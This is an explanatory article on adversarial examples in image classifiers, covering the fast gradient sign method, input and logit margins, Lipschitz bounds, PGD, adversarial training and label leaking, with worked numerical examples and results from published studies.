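# The fast gradient sign method and the link between decision-boundary margin and adversarial vulnerability in image classifiers

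## Image classifiers, decision boundaries and the margin

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Most classifiers today are neural networks. After ordinary training, someone who knows the network can usually change the label of a correctly labelled image with an alteration too small for a person to see. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, makes one with very little computation. It shifts each pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the network's error.

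A shift that small can change the network's label only if the image was already close to the decision boundary, where the label switches. The image's distance to that boundary is its margin, and a common explanation of adversarial examples is that training leaves this margin small. Testing this explanation requires care because researchers use "margin" for several quantities, and a training procedure can increase one without changing the others.

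### From pixels to a loss

Each image in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits is greyscale and has 28 by 28 pixels, so it can be written as a list of 784 brightness values. Scaling each value to lie between 0 and 1 gives a vector x, which is a point in 784-dimensional space. Colour photographs have three values per pixel and need many more dimensions. Image files often store 8 bits per value, so neighbouring brightness levels differ by 1/255, or about 0.004, on this scale.

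A network with k classes turns x into k scores, z_1 to z_k, called logits, and predicts the class with the highest score. For training, the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities. The probability of class i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes. The exponential is an increasing function, so the softmax preserves the ranking of the classes. The cross-entropy loss on an image is the negative logarithm of the probability given to its true class. The loss approaches zero as that probability approaches one, and grows without limit as it approaches zero.

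Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, meaning the rate at which the loss would change with each weight, and the training procedure then changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. With little extra computation, backpropagation also gives the gradient with respect to the input, which is the rate at which the loss would change if each pixel brightened while the weights stayed fixed. Ordinary training does not use this gradient, but an attacker uses it to change the pixels in a direction that raises the loss.

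### The discovery of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image x and a chosen wrong label, they looked for the change r of smallest Euclidean length that made the network assign that label to x + r while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network of realistic size, so they approximated the solution. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for the wrong label, and searched over the weighting.

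The search succeeded on every image tried, for every network studied. AlexNet, a well-known classifier of photographs, labelled a whole column of altered pictures "ostrich". On MNIST, a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units had a test error of 1.64%, yet an average distortion of 0.058 reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. This distortion is a root-mean-square change per pixel, equivalent to a Euclidean length of about 1.6 over 784 pixels. Random noise of strength 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in the same network. Whether a change causes an error depends on its direction, and a random direction almost never causes one.

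Some adversarial examples also fooled networks they were not built for. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves and trained the same architecture on each. Examples built for one network fooled the other only 5.9% of the time at their original distortion. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations to a distortion of 0.1, the rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same strength.

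A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients, as the L-BFGS search requires. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and must either query the network and observe its outputs or build examples on a substitute network that may also fool the target. Claims about margins concern the white-box case, since hiding the weights does not move the decision boundary.

### Two margins

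The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest class scores tie. The input margin of a correctly classified image is the distance in pixel space from that image to the nearest misclassified point. Measuring this distance requires a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (Guo and Zhang, 2021) defines the margin this way for two classes and any p-norm, a family that includes the L2 and L-infinity norms.

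The logit margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class, before the softmax. It is positive exactly when the network classifies the image correctly. Computing it takes one pass through the network, whereas computing the input margin requires a search through hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

Cross-entropy loss depends on the differences between class scores. If y is the true class, the loss equals log(1 + Σ exp(−(z_y − z_j))), where the sum runs over the wrong classes j. The negative of the loss is therefore a lower bound on the logit margin, as *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) points out, and lowering the loss raises that bound. The formula does not include pixel distance. Multiplying the weights and biases of a trained network's last layer by ten makes every logit margin ten times as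 large and lowers the loss on every correctly classified image, but the decision boundary does not move, because scores that tied before still tie.

### The distance to a flat boundary

The input margin of a linear classifier has an exact formula. With two classes, the classifier computes a single score w·x + b, where x is the image and w is a vector of weights, one per pixel. The score is positive for one class and negative for the other, so the boundary is the hyperplane w·x + b = 0. Adding a change r to the image moves it onto the boundary when w·r = −(w·x + b).

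How large can w·r be when r has size 1? That maximum is, by definition, the dual norm of w. A change of size t can then shift the score by at most t times the dual norm, so reaching the boundary takes a change of size at least

|w·x + b| / (dual norm of w),

and a change in the maximising direction gets there with exactly this size. Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, built a method for separating two sets of points on an explicit projection of this kind. For the L2 norm the best direction is along w itself, and the dual norm is again L2. Under an L-infinity limit of 1, each pixel may move by 1 either way, independently of the others. The best choice moves every pixel according to the sign of its weight, for a total of |w_1| + |w_2| + …, the L1 norm. L1 is therefore the dual of L-infinity.

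A two-pixel image shows how the margin depends on the norm. Let x = (0.8, 0.6), w = (3, 4) and b = −4.1, so that the score is 2.4 + 2.4 − 4.1 = 0.7. The L2 norm of w is 5, so the L2 margin is 0.7/5 = 0.14, and the nearest boundary point is (0.716, 0.488). The L1 norm of w is 7, so the L-infinity margin is 0.7/7 = 0.1, and the nearest boundary point is (0.7, 0.5). The L-infinity solution darkens both pixels equally although their weights differ. With n pixels and weights of equal magnitude, the L2 margin is √n times the L-infinity margin, or 28 times for an MNIST digit, so a margin is hard to interpret unless its norm is stated.

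More classes complicate this only slightly. If each class has its own linear score, the boundary between the true class y and a rival j is the hyperplane where z_y − z_j = 0, and its weight vector is w_y − w_j. The input margin is the smallest value of (z_y − z_j) / (dual norm of w_y − w_j) over all rivals. The runner-up in score need not be the nearest. A rival 2 points behind, with a dual norm of 4, lies at distance 0.5, while one 3 points behind with a dual norm of 10 lies at 0.3. Even for linear classifiers, then, the logit margin alone does not fix the input margin. (These formulas also ignore the rule that pixels must stay between 0 and 1, which can only make the true distance longer.)

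Many deep networks are piecewise linear. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, divides the input space into polytopes and computes an affine function on each. The hyperplane formula is exact for such a network if the nearest boundary point lies in the same polytope as the image. Otherwise it is an estimate that uses the gradient of the score difference in place of w.

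### Robust accuracy as a count of margins

The perturbation budget, epsilon, is the largest change the attacker may make to an image, measured in a stated norm. An image withstands every permitted change if the network classifies it correctly and no misclassified point lies within epsilon of it, which means that its input margin exceeds epsilon. Against a perfect attacker, robust accuracy at budget epsilon is therefore the share of images that the network classifies correctly with an input margin above epsilon, counting ties as errors. At a budget of zero, this is ordinary accuracy. The curve of robust accuracy against budget shows the whole distribution of margins.

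If a classifier mislabels one of five images and has margins of 0.02, 0.05, 0.09 and 0.3 on the others, its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.03 is three in five. Training that increased the largest margin from 0.3 to 0.6 would raise the average margin from 0.092 to 0.152, counting the misclassified image as zero, but would leave robust accuracy at 0.03 unchanged. A larger average input margin therefore doesn't prove better robustness at a particular budget, because robust accuracy changes only when an image's margin crosses that budget.

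Real attacks are imperfect, so they give only upper bounds on the margin. An attack that changes the label with a perturbation of size d proves that the margin is at most d, but a failed attack gives no bound, since a better search might find a closer misclassified point. The MNIST distortions of 2013 are upper bounds because L-BFGS only approximated the nearest misclassified point. Published robust accuracies come from the strongest attack the experimenters tried, often projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps where FGSM takes one. These figures can therefore be higher than the true robust accuracy, but not lower.

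Bounds from the other side come from the Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of logits, with L2 norms at both ends. A perturbation of size t moves the logit vector by at most L·t. In the worst case the true class loses L·t/√2 and a rival gains as much, which closes the gap between them by √2·L·t. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, use this to prove that no perturbation smaller than

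(logit margin) / (√2 · L)

can change the predicted class. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, generalise the result to any p-norm, with 2^(1−1/p) in place of √2. For L-infinity the factor is 2, and the Lipschitz constant must then use L-infinity norms at both ends as well.

Multiplying the last layer by ten, as the engineer did, leaves the bound unchanged because L and the logit margin both grow tenfold. The bound is also very loose in practice. L is usually bounded by multiplying bounds for the separate layers, and the eight layer bounds that Szegedy and colleagues computed for AlexNet multiply to about 790,000, even without its normalisation layers. At that value, a logit margin of 10 would guarantee safety only within an L2 radius of about 0.00001. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how loose the guarantee was on a conventionally trained network,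 using a somewhat sharper version of their bound. The smallest adversarial perturbation they could find was about 82 times the guaranteed radius, and the true margin lies between the two. Overestimating the global Lipschitz constant contributed a factor of 39.9 to the difference. Small Lipschitz bounds rule out nearby adversarial examples, as the 2013 paper noted, but large ones do not establish that any exist.

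### What a margin explanation has to settle

Small input margins and low robust accuracy are the same property when measured on the same images and in the same norm. Small margins therefore don't explain why a network is fragile unless we also know why the margins are small. Guo and Zhang infer that ordinary training does not produce large margins, since otherwise adversarial vulnerability would not be a serious problem. Their inference is sound, but it doesn't explain how ordinary training leaves the margins small.

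Training choices have some effect on the margin. When Szegedy and colleagues raised the penalty on large weights in a linear MNIST classifier from 0.0001 to 1, the distortion needed to fool it on all its training images rose from 0.062 to 0.14, but test error also rose, from 7.4% to 20%. Part of the problem may not come from training. The slides *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, from a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, record an audience suggestion that in very high dimensions most points will be close to some boundary unless the margin is very large. The presenter also objected that a Lipschitz constant is a global property, so it explains a local failure poorly. Why does training leave ordinary networks with such small input margins, and how much do the loss, the optimiser and the data each contribute?

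Most procedures called margin maximisation act on the logits, on a hidden layer, or on distances measured only for the training images. Guo and Zhang warn that networks distort distances between pixel space and their internal representations, so a wide margin in one need not be wide in the other. This leaves open whether increasing any of these margins also increases the input margin on unseen images.

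## The fast gradient sign method

An attacker can tell from the weights of a linear classifier which way to change each pixel. A deep network has no single weight vector that gives these directions, but backpropagation gives the gradient of its loss at any image, and Goodfellow and colleagues used that gradient in place of the weights. Their attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, while the L-BFGS search of 2013 needs many.

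### Deriving the step

Let J(x, y) be the loss of a trained network on an image x of true class y, and let g be the gradient of J with respect to the pixel values. For a small change r,

J(x + r, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g·r.

The attacker wants the highest loss that a change of at most ε per pixel can produce. Only the term g·r depends on r, and it has the same form as the change in a linear score, with g in place of w. The best change therefore moves every pixel by the full ε according to the sign of its gradient:

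r = ε · sign(g).

The perturbation r = ε·sign(g) raises the linearised loss by ε(|g_1| + |g_2| + …), which is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient g. It changes pixels with small gradients as much as pixels with large ones, because the L-infinity norm counts only the largest change, so changing the other pixels by the same amount doesn't increase it. If the L2 norm is limited to ε instead, the perturbation that raises the linearised loss most is r = ε·g divided by the L2 norm of g, which concentrates the change on the pixels with the largest gradients.

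The attack has five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for its true class.
2. Backpropagate to find the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value.
3. Replace each component of the gradient with its sign, which is +1, −1 or 0.
4. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to the image.
5. Clip every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1, and classify the result.

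Clipping keeps the image valid and doesn't limit the attack any more than the valid pixel range already does. For example, a pixel at 0.99 with a positive gradient can rise by at most 0.01 in a valid image, and the clipped step raises it by that amount.

The attack can fail because a higher loss does not guarantee a wrong label, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. With ten classes, the label must be wrong once the loss exceeds ln 10 (about 2.30), because the true class then has a probability below one tenth and some other class has more. If the loss is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the true class has more than half the probability, so the label must be right. Between these values, the label depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other nine classes.

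An attacker who wants one particular wrong label can lower the loss for that label. The one-step formula, which *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) gives, is

x − ε · sign(∇J(x, y_target)),

where ∇ again means the gradient with respect to the pixels. A common choice of target is the class to which the network gives the lowest probability. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, chose it because ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, contains many near-duplicates. An untargeted attack on it may do no more than turn one breed of sled dog into another.

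### Where the step is exact

Logistic regression is a linear classifier for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. It computes a score s = w·x + b, and its cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−y·s)). This loss is curved, so the linear approximation above is inaccurate for large steps, but FGSM still finds exactly the image in the box with the highest loss.

The loss depends on the image only through y·s and rises as y·s falls, so maximising the loss means minimising y·s. Adding r to the image changes y·s by y·(w·r). If no entry of r can exceed ε in size, this change is lowest at r = −ε·y·sign(w), where it equals −ε times the L1 norm of w. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is a negative multiple of y·w at every point, so multiplying its sign by ε gives exactly this r.

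If we ignore clipping, FGSM changes logistic regression's label for a correctly classified image once ε exceeds |w·x + b| divided by the L1 norm of w, which is the L-infinity margin from the hyperplane formula. So if FGSM fails on logistic regression, no permitted change can succeed. A failed attack on a deep network does not guarantee this.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell threes from sevens in MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits and 99% of the same digits after an FGSM step with ε = 0.25.

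### An example with 3,072 pixel values

CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 values. Suppose a linear classifier separates two of the classes, each of its weights is either +0.02 or −0.02, and the attacker's budget is 8/255, or about 0.031.

The L1 norm of the weights is 3,072 × 0.02 = 61.44, so FGSM moves the score by 61.44 × 8/255, or about 1.93. Random noise of the same size, which adds or subtracts 8/255 at each value with equal probability, moves the score by zero on average because most contributions cancel. The standard deviation of the noise's effect is 0.02 × 8/255 × √3,072, or about 0.035. FGSM's effect is larger than this standard deviation by a factor of √3,072, or about 55.

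An image with a score of 1.5 has an L-infinity margin of 1.5/61.44, or about 0.024, which is roughly six brightness levels out of 255. FGSM lowers its score to −0.43, which changes the label. The random noise would have to deviate by 43 standard deviations to do the same. Testing with random noise is therefore a poor way to measure margins.

### The attacks of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked several kinds of classifier, including softmax classifiers and maxout networks. A softmax classifier extends logistic regression to many classes, and a maxout network is a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions.

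| Classifier | Images | ε | Error after FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | – |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

On MNIST, a budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range, and the change is plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the altered digits. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applies to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not equivalent to 0.1 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

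Their best-known example used a far smaller change, with ε = 0.007. GoogLeNet, a deep network trained on ImageNet, correctly labelled a photograph as a panda, but after an FGSM step it labelled the altered image a gibbon with high confidence. On GoogLeNet's input scale, this ε corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. The example is a single chosen image, so it doesn't provide an error rate.

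Kurakin and colleagues later measured error rates at that scale by attacking Inception v3, another ImageNet network, on all 50,000 validation images. At ε = 2, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, FGSM roughly halved the network's accuracy, so a large share of ordinary photographs had an L-infinity margin of at most two brightness levels. Accuracy then stayed about the same up to ε = 32 and approached zero only near ε = 128, where people could no longer recognise the pictures either.

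### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a single step along the gradient works because networks are too linear. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested that adversarial examples might lie in many tiny pockets, scattered through image space like the rational numbers among the reals, and others had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

Their argument begins with a linear classifier. If it has n weights of average magnitude m, an FGSM step changes its score by ε·m·n. The step's L-infinity norm is ε however many pixels the image has, but its effect on the score grows with n. With enough pixels, changes too small for an 8-bit image to record can add up to a large change in the output. The same argument applies to deep networks because engineers build them from nearly linear parts, such as ReLU and maxout units, which are easier to train.

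"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports three observations, besides the success of FGSM, that support the linear explanation. First, as an image of a 4 moved steadily along its FGSM direction, the ten logits of a maxout network followed nearly straight lines with a few bends. The wrong labels persisted over wide ranges of ε, which would not happen if adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets. Second, different classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. On adversarial examples that fooled both a maxout network and a simple softmax classifier, the two chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, as one would expect if the deep network resembled a linear classifier trained on the same data. Third, an RBF network, which is far from linear because its units respond only near stored points, had low confidence in its mistakes. FGSM still gave it an error rate of 55.4% on MNIST,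 but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%.

Tanay and Griffin (2016) pointed out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the argument about dimension is incomplete, because the score itself may grow with the number of pixels, just as the change in the score does. In the CIFAR-10 example above, doubling the number of weights would halve the margin only if the score stayed at 1.5. If the added pixels carried the same evidence as the old ones, the score would also double and the margin would not change.

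They tested this by enlarging the threes and sevens of MNIST from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and adding a little noise to both versions. On each version they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier whose boundary is chosen to leave a wide gap on either side. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Causing errors on 99% of the test digits required an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both changes amount to about 0.16 per pixel, although the large images have about fifty times as many dimensions.

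Tanay and Griffin also built two classes of images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in its left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on these images gives weights near zero to the left half and equal weights to the right half. To reach the boundary, an attacker must turn the right half mid-grey by changing each of its 5,000 pixels by 0.5. Going further produces a genuine member of the other class. This classifier is linear and works in 10,000 dimensions, so linearity and high dimension together do not guarantee a small margin.

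Dimension may still matter, despite the result for the enlarged digits. Interpolated pixels repeat the information in their neighbours, so the score was bound to grow at the same rate as the sum of the weights' magnitudes. If the extra pixels' contributions largely cancelled, that sum would grow faster than the score, and the margin would shrink. Explaining small margins requires identifying when this happens.

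### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that natural images occupy a thin part of image space. The decision boundary extends outside that part, where no training images constrain its position, so it can tilt until it lies close to the images and still separate them correctly.

For linear classifiers they made this precise. Take the average image of each class and draw the line between the two averages. The classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearer average has a boundary perpendicular to this line, at its midpoint. Now take any other linear boundary through the midpoint, and let δ be the angle between its weight vector and the line. The L2 distance from each average image to the boundary is then

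(half the distance between the averages) × cos δ.

The distance is greatest at δ = 0 and approaches zero as δ approaches 90°. Tanay and Griffin call δ the deviation angle.

A large angle need not reduce accuracy. Tanay and Griffin gave an example with normally distributed data in which the images' variance along one direction was a millionth of their variance along the direction that separates the classes. When they tilted the boundary along the low-variance direction from 9° to 81°, only 0.2% of the images changed label. If the tilt is at right angles to the line between the class averages, the same rotation reduces the distance from the average images to the boundary by a factor of cos 9°/cos 81°, or about 6.3.

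Overfitting can produce such tilts. Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs on images of threes and sevens at seven strengths of regularisation, the penalty that discourages a classifier from fitting every training image. The deviation angle rose from about 4° under the strongest penalty to about 83° under the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. Under the three weakest penalties, training error approached zero, test error rose, and the boundary tilted along directions in which the digits vary little.

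They then replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white problem with pure noise. An SVM that could tolerate some training errors kept a deviation angle of about 3°. A hard-margin SVM, which must classify every training image correctly, deviated by about 87°. It separated the noise images using directions that carried no information about the classes, and an almost invisible change was enough to fool it. Hard-margin training maximises the smallest L2 distance in pixel space from any training image to the boundary, but enlarging that distance here brought the typical image closer to the boundary.

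Regularisation also failed when it acted on rescaled pixels. Tanay and Griffin normalised each pixel of the digits separately before training and chose the penalty that gave the best accuracy. Test error fell to 1.2%, but the deviation angle was about 86° in the original pixel space. Rescaling had magnified the pixels that hardly vary, so a large change in the rescaled space could be tiny in the image.

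All these experiments used linear classifiers. Tanay and Griffin conjectured that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear form of tilting. Their main reason was that GoogLeNet's adversarial perturbations look noisy, like those of their overfitted SVMs. This resemblance suggests a common cause but does not establish one.

### How linear are networks along the attack?

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linearity of deep networks directly. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and their algorithm finds every point where a straight line through image space crosses from one linear piece to the next. They counted the pieces along the line from an image to its misclassified FGSM version and compared this with the count for a random change of the same size.

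Both paths crossed many pieces, whereas they would have stayed within one if the networks were linear around their images. For one set of normally trained networks, the FGSM path crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as the random path, with the middle half of the ratios between 0.99 and 1.76. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that they had falsified the assumption behind the linear explanation.

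Many short pieces with similar slopes would still make the gradient at the image a good guide, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradients as well as counting the pieces. Averaged along the path, the gradients differed from the one at the original image by more than 250%. This is much stronger evidence than the number of pieces, and it agrees with the results on Inception v3. If the score were linear, a step of 32 would have sixteen times the effect of a step of 2, but the accuracy of Inception v3 was about the same after either step.

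Still, FGSM can succeed with a poor linear approximation. It uses only the signs of the gradient, and Goodfellow and colleagues required only that the direction have a positive dot product with the gradient and that ε be large enough. Linearity therefore explains fairly well why one crude step so often works, but much less well why margins are small. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces along the same change in the input, so the robust networks were more linear. A linear score can give an image a wide or narrow margin, depending on how steep its slope is relative to the size of the score.

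### Using FGSM to bound the margin

Running FGSM at one ε shows only whether that perturbation changes the label. To bound an image's margin, an attacker computes the sign vector once and tries several values of ε along it. The smallest value tried that produces a wrong label is an upper bound on the L-infinity margin. The search requires one backward pass in total and one forward pass for each value tried.

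The true margin may be much smaller, because the search covers only one line through image space. Wiyatno and colleagues note this limitation. They report that DeepFool, an attack that re-estimates the nearest boundary at each step, finds perturbations about five times smaller than FGSM's on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

A two-pixel example shows how one step misses a nearer boundary. The image is (0.5, 0.5), and the true class has two rivals, A and B. After a change (r_1, r_2), the true class leads A by 2 − 4r_1 and leads B by 3 + 5r_1 − 5r_2. The boundary with B is the nearest, at an L-infinity distance of 0.3, and the attacker reaches it by darkening the first pixel and brightening the second. The boundary with A is at a distance of 0.5.

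The gradient of the cross-entropy loss combines the directions towards both rivals, weighted by their probabilities. A's score is closer to that of the correct class, so A has e times the probability of B and outweighs it in the gradient component for the first pixel. Both components are positive, so FGSM brightens both pixels. This leaves the lead over B unchanged at 3 and reaches the boundary with A at ε = 0.5. With a budget of 0.4, FGSM fails even though adversarial examples exist within that budget. A targeted step towards B would find one, which is a reason to try several targets before concluding that an image is safe.

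In this example the scores are linear, and FGSM fails because there is more than one rival class. FGSM can also fail when the loss is curved, because the gradient at the image can point away from nearby regions of high loss. Wiyatno and colleagues describe a remedy by Tramèr and colleagues, called R+FGSM. It uses part of the perturbation budget for a random step, computes the gradient at the new point, and uses the rest for an FGSM step from there.

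### Repeating the step

Kurakin and colleagues extended FGSM by taking many small steps and computing a new gradient after each. Their basic iterative method changes each pixel by one brightness level per step. With a budget of 8 levels, it takes ten steps and clips each pixel to within 8 levels of its original value after every step. The method caused more errors than FGSM on Inception v3 at every budget below 48. The iterative version that aims at the least likely class caused most images to be misclassified even at fairly small budgets.

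Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same procedure with random starting points. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. For an L-infinity budget ε and a step size α smaller than ε, it works as follows:

1. Choose a random point within ε of the original image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
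3. Move every pixel by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip each pixel to within ε of its value in x, and to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Start again from other random points, and count the attack as successful if any run ends in a wrong label.

Step 4, the projection, replaces the image with the nearest permitted one. If the signs of the gradient never changed between steps, every pixel would keep moving in one direction until it reached its limit, and PGD would end at the FGSM image. PGD therefore improves on FGSM only when the signs change or a different starting point leads to a different final image.

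The two-pixel example shows why a random start helps. With a budget of 0.4, small steps from the original image brighten both pixels to the limit and stop at (0.9, 0.9), where the true class still leads. Starting points with a darker first pixel or a brighter second one tend to lead towards B instead. With very small steps, about two in five starting points in the box end at (0.1, 0.9), which the classifier labels B, so a few random restarts will usually find the error.

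Mądry and colleagues studied how much PGD's starting point matters for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In each run, the loss rose quickly and levelled off after a few steps. For several images they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme values. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the box, so the runs had found many different adversarial examples of similar strength. Some were in directions whose dot product with the original gradient was negative. Under the linear approximation, the loss falls in those directions, so no FGSM search from the original image would have found these examples.

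From these results Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD. They acknowledged that there might be isolated points of higher loss that such attacks would miss. A failed PGD attack is thus better evidence of a wide margin than a failed FGSM attack, but it may still have failed because the attack was too weak. In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) note that high accuracy in published benchmarks may likewise come from a robust network or from a weak implementation of the attack.

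PGD, the stronger attack, also takes more computation. Ten steps of PGD need ten backward passes per image for each restart, while FGSM needs one. The difference is small when researchers test a finished network, but it becomes large when they attack every training image repeatedly during training.

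## Training on fast gradient sign examples

Adversarial training means training a network on attacked versions of its training images and regenerating those images as the weights change. L-BFGS was too slow for extensive experiments of this kind, but FGSM was fast enough for Goodfellow and colleagues to attack every batch afresh. They trained on the mixed objective

α · J(x, y) + (1 − α) · J(x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)), y),

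which averages the loss on the original image and the loss on its FGSM version. They set α to 0.5, their first guess, and did not tune it.

The derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it exists, so the weight update treats the perturbation as fixed. The update lowers the loss on the current adversarial image but does not account for how the new weights will change the next attack.

### Adversarial logistic regression

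For logistic regression with labels y = ±1 and score s = w·x + b, FGSM lowers y·s by exactly ε times the L1 norm of w, written ‖w‖₁. Training on the attacked images alone therefore minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y·s)).

The loss on an image is below ln 2 only if y·s exceeds ε‖w‖₁, which means that the image's L-infinity margin, y·s/‖w‖₁, exceeds ε.

Larger weights can lower the ordinary cross-entropy loss on an image while raising its adversarial loss. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, the L1 norm was 61.44, the budget ε was 8/255 and one image had a score of 1.5. Doubling the weights and the bias leaves the boundary where it was but cuts the ordinary loss on that image from 0.20 to 0.05. The adversarial loss is computed after subtracting ε times the L1 norm, or 1.93, from the score. This gives a score of −0.43 and a loss of 0.93, which rises to 1.21 when the weights and bias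 are doubled. For any image closer than ε to the boundary, scaling up the weights and bias raises the adversarial loss, which can fall below ln 2 only if the boundary moves away from the image.

L1 weight decay also penalises ‖w‖₁, but it adds λ‖w‖₁ to the training loss regardless of the margins. In adversarial training, if y·s is held fixed, an image's loss grows with ‖w‖₁ at a rate of ε times the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong class on the attacked image. At an attacked score of 5, that probability is 0.7%, so the penalty almost disappears. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore considered weight decay more pessimistic. They also warned that the adversarial penalty may not disappear if the classifier is too simple to fit the data, and that adversarial training then makes the fit worse.

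Weight decay overestimates the damage an adversarial perturbation can do even more when there are many classes, because it treats each class's score as if the attacker could perturb it separately. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports that adversarial training of maxout networks on MNIST worked well with ε = 0.25, but an L1 weight decay coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but did not improve its test error.

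### The MNIST results of 2014

Adversarial training lowered the error on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84% for a maxout network that already used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged each layer from 240 units to 1,600. The larger network overfitted slightly without adversarial training and had an error of 1.14%, but with it the error averaged 0.782% over five training runs.

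Adversarial training reduced the network's error rate on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25 from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its average confidence on the examples it still misclassified was 81.4%.

Random noise of the same size gave almost no protection. A network trained with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, and one trained with uniform noise between those limits misclassified 90.4%. The effects of random noise on the score largely cancel, so a noisy training image is often no harder to classify than the original, and sometimes easier.

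Adversarial examples also transferred between the original network and the adversarially trained one. Examples built on the original network caused an error rate of 19.6% on the adversarially trained network, and examples built on the adversarially trained network caused an error rate of 40.9% on the original. The 19.6% is reassuring in one respect, since the attack did not use the adversarially trained network's gradients, so misleading gradients in that network could not have weakened it. But it is higher than the 17.9% from FGSM on the adversarially trained network itself, although an attacker who has the weights should do at least as well as one who lacks them.

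Together, these attacks show that at least 19.6% of the test digits were misclassified or had an L-infinity margin of at most 0.25, but they don't bound the margins of the rest.

### Label leaking

The first clear sign that FGSM accuracy could be misleading came from experiments on ImageNet. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* trained Inception v3 networks on batches in which half the images were adversarial, with ε drawn at random for each image because a network trained at one fixed ε became robust only to that value.

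A network trained and tested with FGSM correctly classified 76.6% of the unaltered validation images and 88.7% of the attacked ones at ε = 8 (on the 0 to 255 brightness scale), so FGSM was making the images easier to classify. The network's true robust accuracy could not exceed 76.6%, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged.

The researchers called this label leaking. They believed the network had learned to predict the label from the perturbation, because FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient and changes the image in a simple, predictable way. The effect disappeared when they trained and tested with single steps towards the least likely class, which do not use the true label. Accuracy was then 77.3% on unaltered images and 73.4% at ε = 8. The 2014 MNIST network also leaked labels, but only 79 of 10,000 at ε = 0.3, and the much larger number of errors caused by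 FGSM had hidden the effect. The researchers advised against using FGSM with true labels to measure robustness.

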